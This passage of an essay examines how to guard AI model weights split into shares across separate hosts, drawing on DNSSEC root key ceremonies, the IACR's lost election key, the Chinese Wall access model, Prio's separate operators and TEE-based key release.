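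Verisign sends a file of keys to be signed. To verify the file, either someone from Verisign reads out its hash, by phone or in person, or software traces it back to the previous file. The hardware security module (HSM) then signs the keys, and the staff switch it off and return everything to sealed bags and the safes.

Everyone at the ceremony follows a written script. PTI streams and records it in front of outside witnesses, then posts the video, the script and the software online. Davies says the design mainly guards against undetected access, because PTI can replace the KSK if it learns of a break-in. A model owner can likewise refresh the shares after losing one.

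PTI lets each trusted person hold only one role. The crypto officers and recovery key share holders come from outside PTI, ICANN and Verisign. Nobody who helps control the KSK may help control Verisign's key, and auditors may not help control either. The rule against sharing people between PTI and Verisign is the closest equivalent to disjoint custody across hosts, but it is much easier to apply because the two companies work together openly and can compare names.

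PTI says these requirements keep the chance of a colluding group below one in a million if 5% of trusted people are dishonest. For one site with two people in each staff role and seven crypto officers, the chance is about one in three million, assuming each person's honesty is independent of the others'. If one person could fill every role, the chance would be at least one in 20.

PTI's list of roles allowed to serve both sites would be a poor model for hosts. Each PTI site has the complete key, so a thief needs to succeed at only one and gains little from a witness who works at both. Hosts hold different shares, so a person who works at two of them may get closer to the threshold.

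### A jammed safe, a pandemic and a lost key

On February 11, 2020, the day before the 40th ceremony, workers in El Segundo were replacing the locks on the safes. The manufacturer was discontinuing the old model, according to *Drilling for the KSK* (2020), an account from APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry. The workers replaced one lock without trouble, but the other lock's bolt didn't move, even though the lock indicated that the combination was correct.

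A locksmith drilled the safe's lock for about 20 hours over two days, setting off its anti-tampering mechanisms. Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, announced on February 15 that the safe was open. PTI held the ceremony four days late, which did no harm because Verisign didn't need the new signatures until April. A host that lost access to its share would have no such spare time, and the model would stop at once if all three shares were necessary.

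Drilling also bypasses a custodian, since it opens the safe without the safe controller's combination. PTI requires an administrator and a witness to oversee any forced opening and check the safe's contents. A host needs a similar rule for emergency repairs, because a thief might cause an emergency to get past the normal controls.

Two months later the pandemic stopped the custodians from traveling. PTI moved the April ceremony from Culpeper to El Segundo and allowed only its own and ICANN's staff into the room. Four of the seven crypto officers sent their credentials to four stand-ins in Los Angeles, joined by video and could interrupt. PTI signed nine months of keys instead of three, so it didn't need another ceremony until February 2021.

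Several people still had to act together that day, but they presumably all worked for two affiliated organizations. The outside custodians could watch and object but no longer physically controlled their credentials. PTI got approval from ICANN's board in advance and revised its practice statement to allow for such emergencies. Davies called the worldwide dispersal of roles, which is meant to prevent collusion, "your worst enemy when recovering from this kind of threat."

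The pandemic also disrupted a plan to replace the KSK every three years, according to CircleID. The key that began signing in October 2018 stayed in use for eight years. ICANN reported that the switch to a new key on October 11, 2026 went as planned, although some systems were affected (JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026)).

A missing custodian can do permanent damage if the threshold is too strict. The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) split the key to its 2025 election among three trustees and required all three to decrypt the result. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part. Nobody could decrypt the result, so the IACR voided the election.

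NDTV reports that the IACR will now require only two of the three keys. If each trustee had a 1% chance of losing a key, the change would cut the chance of a void election from about 3% to 0.03%. It would also let any two trustees read the votes together, which previously took all three.

### A Chinese wall for technicians

PTI assigns people to roles in advance. A maintenance firm might prefer to send whoever is free, which a rule from finance allows up to a point. *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) gives a mathematical model of how financial firms keep analysts from using one client's secrets to advise its competitor.

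The model groups each company's files together, and groups competing companies into a conflict class. A new analyst may open any company's files. After reading those of Oil Company A, the analyst can still open a bank's files but not those of Oil Company B. An analyst u may open a file f only if, for every file g that u has already opened,

company(f) = company(g) or class(f) ≠ class(g).

The decision depends on what the analyst has seen before, not on rank or clearance, so the system has to record every access.

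With split weights, each model would be a conflict class, and each host's share would correspond to one company's files. A technician who had worked on host A's share of a model could not work on host B's or C's share of it. The technician could work on a different model at B, but only if B kept the two models on separate machines, because otherwise access to one server might give access to both models.

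Brewer and Nash prove that the minimum number of people needed equals the number of companies in the largest conflict class, so three hosts need at least three technicians. They also warn that letting people choose freely where they work can leave a company with no one allowed to work there. If four technicians each took their first job at one of the three hosts at random, there would be a 56% chance of this happening to at least one host. A contractor would therefore have to assign at least some people in advance.

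Illness causes a similar problem. In the paper's example, managers want one analyst to cover for a sick colleague and need to know whether that analyst has already read a rival's files. Hosts have an option that a bank doesn't, because they can refresh the shares. If A urgently needed a technician from B, B could close the technician's access, and the hosts could then refresh the shares before the technician moved to A. At worst, the technician would arrive with an outdated copy of B's share. This fails if the technician left behind a device or program that can still read B's new share, so B should check for one before the refresh.

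The model also covers indirect leaks. One analyst could copy an oil company's secrets into a bank's file, where a colleague who advises the rival oil company could read them. Hosts might have a similar leak if host A's technician uploaded a copy of a server's memory to the contractor's support site and host B's technician downloaded it.

To stop such leaks, Brewer and Nash restrict where people can write. Kessler (1992), in *On the Chinese Wall Model*, found that under the original rule a person could write to only one file, and only early on. That would be unworkable for technicians, who file reports all day. Kessler's version extends the walls as information moves. Once A's memory dump was on the support site, the site would be off limits to anyone who worked on B's share. Banning such uploads would be simpler for the hosts.

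A bank can keep the access record itself because its analysts and files are in one firm, but competing hosts have no common record. A maintenance contractor may also not want to report a conflict if it would lose work as a result.

The model owner could pay an independent registrar to keep the record, using scrambled identity numbers as in the private comparison of staff lists. Before issuing someone a badge or a login, each host would send the registrar that person's scrambled number and receive only a yes or a no.

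The registrar's staff should have no access to any share, for the same reason that PTI excludes auditors. A staff member could still improperly clear an accomplice, so two of them should approve every change to the record. The record also has to track people rather than accounts. Brewer and Nash define a user as a human being, because someone could otherwise bypass the wall by using two programs. Hosts would therefore need to check identity documents in person, as PTI does.

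### Prio and its separate operators

Prio is a method for computing statistics from shares, and separate organizations have run it for real users. Mozilla and ISRG run a Firefox statistics system based on Prio, as Dauterman and colleagues note. During the pandemic, ISRG and the National Cancer Institute, part of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), each ran a server for data from phones that warned people about exposure to Covid-19.

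Suppose three phones report 1, 0 and 1, where 1 means that the phone showed a warning. Each phone splits its number modulo 11 and sends one share to each server.

| | ISRG's server | NIH's server | Total modulo 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First phone | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Second phone | 9 | 2 | 0 |
| Third phone | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| Sum modulo 11 | 9 | 4 | 2 |

The servers' sums show that two phones gave warnings, but neither server can identify which ones. In a diagram by MITRE (2023), an American research nonprofit, the two servers send their results to a MITRE server, which sends the statistics to public health authorities.

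*Exposure Notifications Private Analytics* (Geoghegan, 2022) gives ISRG's account of running the system's two servers on different clouds, Amazon's and Google's, so that neither company had both shares. A program on Amazon's cloud therefore had to exchange credentials four times before it could fetch a file from Google's. Each step had a security purpose, but a mistake in setting up any of them could undo the protection of splitting the data.

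Testing was also difficult. A full test needed two phones, a server to receive their data and both of the servers that computed on shares. These belonged to at least three organizations, which didn't even share a calendar server. Errors were hard to trace because the system is designed to make a corrupted intermediate result look the same as a correct one. Hosts running a model on shares would have this problem too, with far more intermediate results.

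The separation had limits. ISRG had to make its software portable between clouds, which suggests that both servers ran much the same code, so one flaw might have affected both. The phones also relied on a certificate authority controlled by Apple to confirm which encryption keys belonged to the servers. Anyone who took over that authority and could intercept the phones' uploads might have been able to substitute false keys and read both shares.

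ISRG has since built Divvi Up, a service in which it acts as the second operator for other organizations' statistics, and has helped draft a standard that lets separately written servers work together. A similar nonprofit could hold one share for each of several AI developers. Shares of different models can't be combined, so taking on more customers would not bring it closer to any threshold.

Prio shows that independent organizations can compute on shares at scale. But its servers mostly add up numbers, and the secrets are many small facts about phone users. A thief would learn very little from both shares of one phone's report, but could reconstruct the whole model from enough of its shares. A model's hosts would therefore probably need stricter separation than Prio's operators, and they would also need much faster connections to one another.

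### Guarding a key instead of a share

PTI's ceremonies suit a key that fits on a credential-sized device and stays in a safe for most of the year. A share of a model's weights might take up 560 gigabytes and be in use day and night. If each host ran its share on 100 servers, and each server needed one hands-on repair a year, the three hosts would need 300 repairs a year. Bringing in nine people for each repair, some of them by plane, would be impractical.

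The custodians could instead guard a small key that decrypts the share. They would meet to approve a list of software versions and machines. When a server started, its trusted execution environment (TEE) would send a signed report of the code it was running. A key service, built around an HSM, would check the report against the list and send the key to that TEE alone. The share would then be readable only inside the TEE.

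| | Custodians guard the share | Custodians guard its key |
|---|---|---|
| When they have to act | At every repair or login that could expose the share | When the list of code or machines changes |
| Replacing a drive | Two people from that host's team | One technician, since the drive is encrypted |
| Protection while the model runs | People watching each other | The TEE |
| Main weakness | Too many visits to supervise well | Physical attacks on the TEE; flaws in approved code |

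Guarding the key is much more practical for daily repairs, but the custodians have no control over the share once the key service releases the key. Removing a machine from the list doesn't remove the share from its memory, so the host also has to shut the machine down. Some physical attacks can defeat a TEE, so two people should still be present whenever someone opens a running server.

Each host also needs its own key service. A single service that released the keys for all three hosts would be a new common link, much like an engineer who can deploy code everywhere. Even with separate services, the hosts could still fail in the same way if they all chose the same custodians.

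Suppose each key service needs three of seven custodians, as the KSK does. If the same seven people serve all three hosts, any three of them can release every key. If each host has a different seven, releasing every key takes nine people, three from each host. If 5% of people are dishonest, as PTI assumes, the chance that the custodians include enough dishonest people to release every key is about one in 270 with a shared panel and one in 19 million with separate panels.

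The second figure is too optimistic because it holds only if dishonest people turn up independently of one another and a thief has no other route, such as the model owner's own copies. The owner should still avoid a shared panel, since finding 14 more custodians costs little compared with running three hosts.

### Staffing, slower repairs and absent custodians

Separate staff cost more because hosts can't fill gaps from a common pool. Keeping one position filled around the clock takes 4.2 people who each work 40 hours a week, so a two-person team takes 8.4. If the three hosts were close enough to share one team, they would need about nine people. With separate teams, they would need about 26, before allowing for holidays and illness.

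Key custodians don't need to be on site all day, but somebody has to recruit, check and replace them. PTI repeats background checks at least every five years. Its crypto officers and recovery key share holders represent the internet's technical community and have no contractual duty to attend. This seems to work for a public resource that many engineers care about. A company protecting its own product would presumably have to pay its custodians.

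Repairs also take longer when a technician has to wait for a second person from the right team. If each of three hosts had one failure a month that stopped the model, and each wait added two hours, users would lose another 72 hours a year. Spare servers that the custodians had approved in advance would prevent most of this delay.

A lower threshold protects against ordinary absences. If each of seven custodians is unavailable 10% of the time, a host that needs three of them will be short about 0.02% of the time, and a host that needs five will be short about 2.6% of the time. These figures don't cover a pandemic or a closed border, which can keep all seven away at once.

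The hosts can prepare for that by approving extra machines and an emergency version of the software in advance, much as PTI prepared by signing nine months of keys. Each extra approval gives a thief one more machine or program to attack, so the approvals should expire after a few months.
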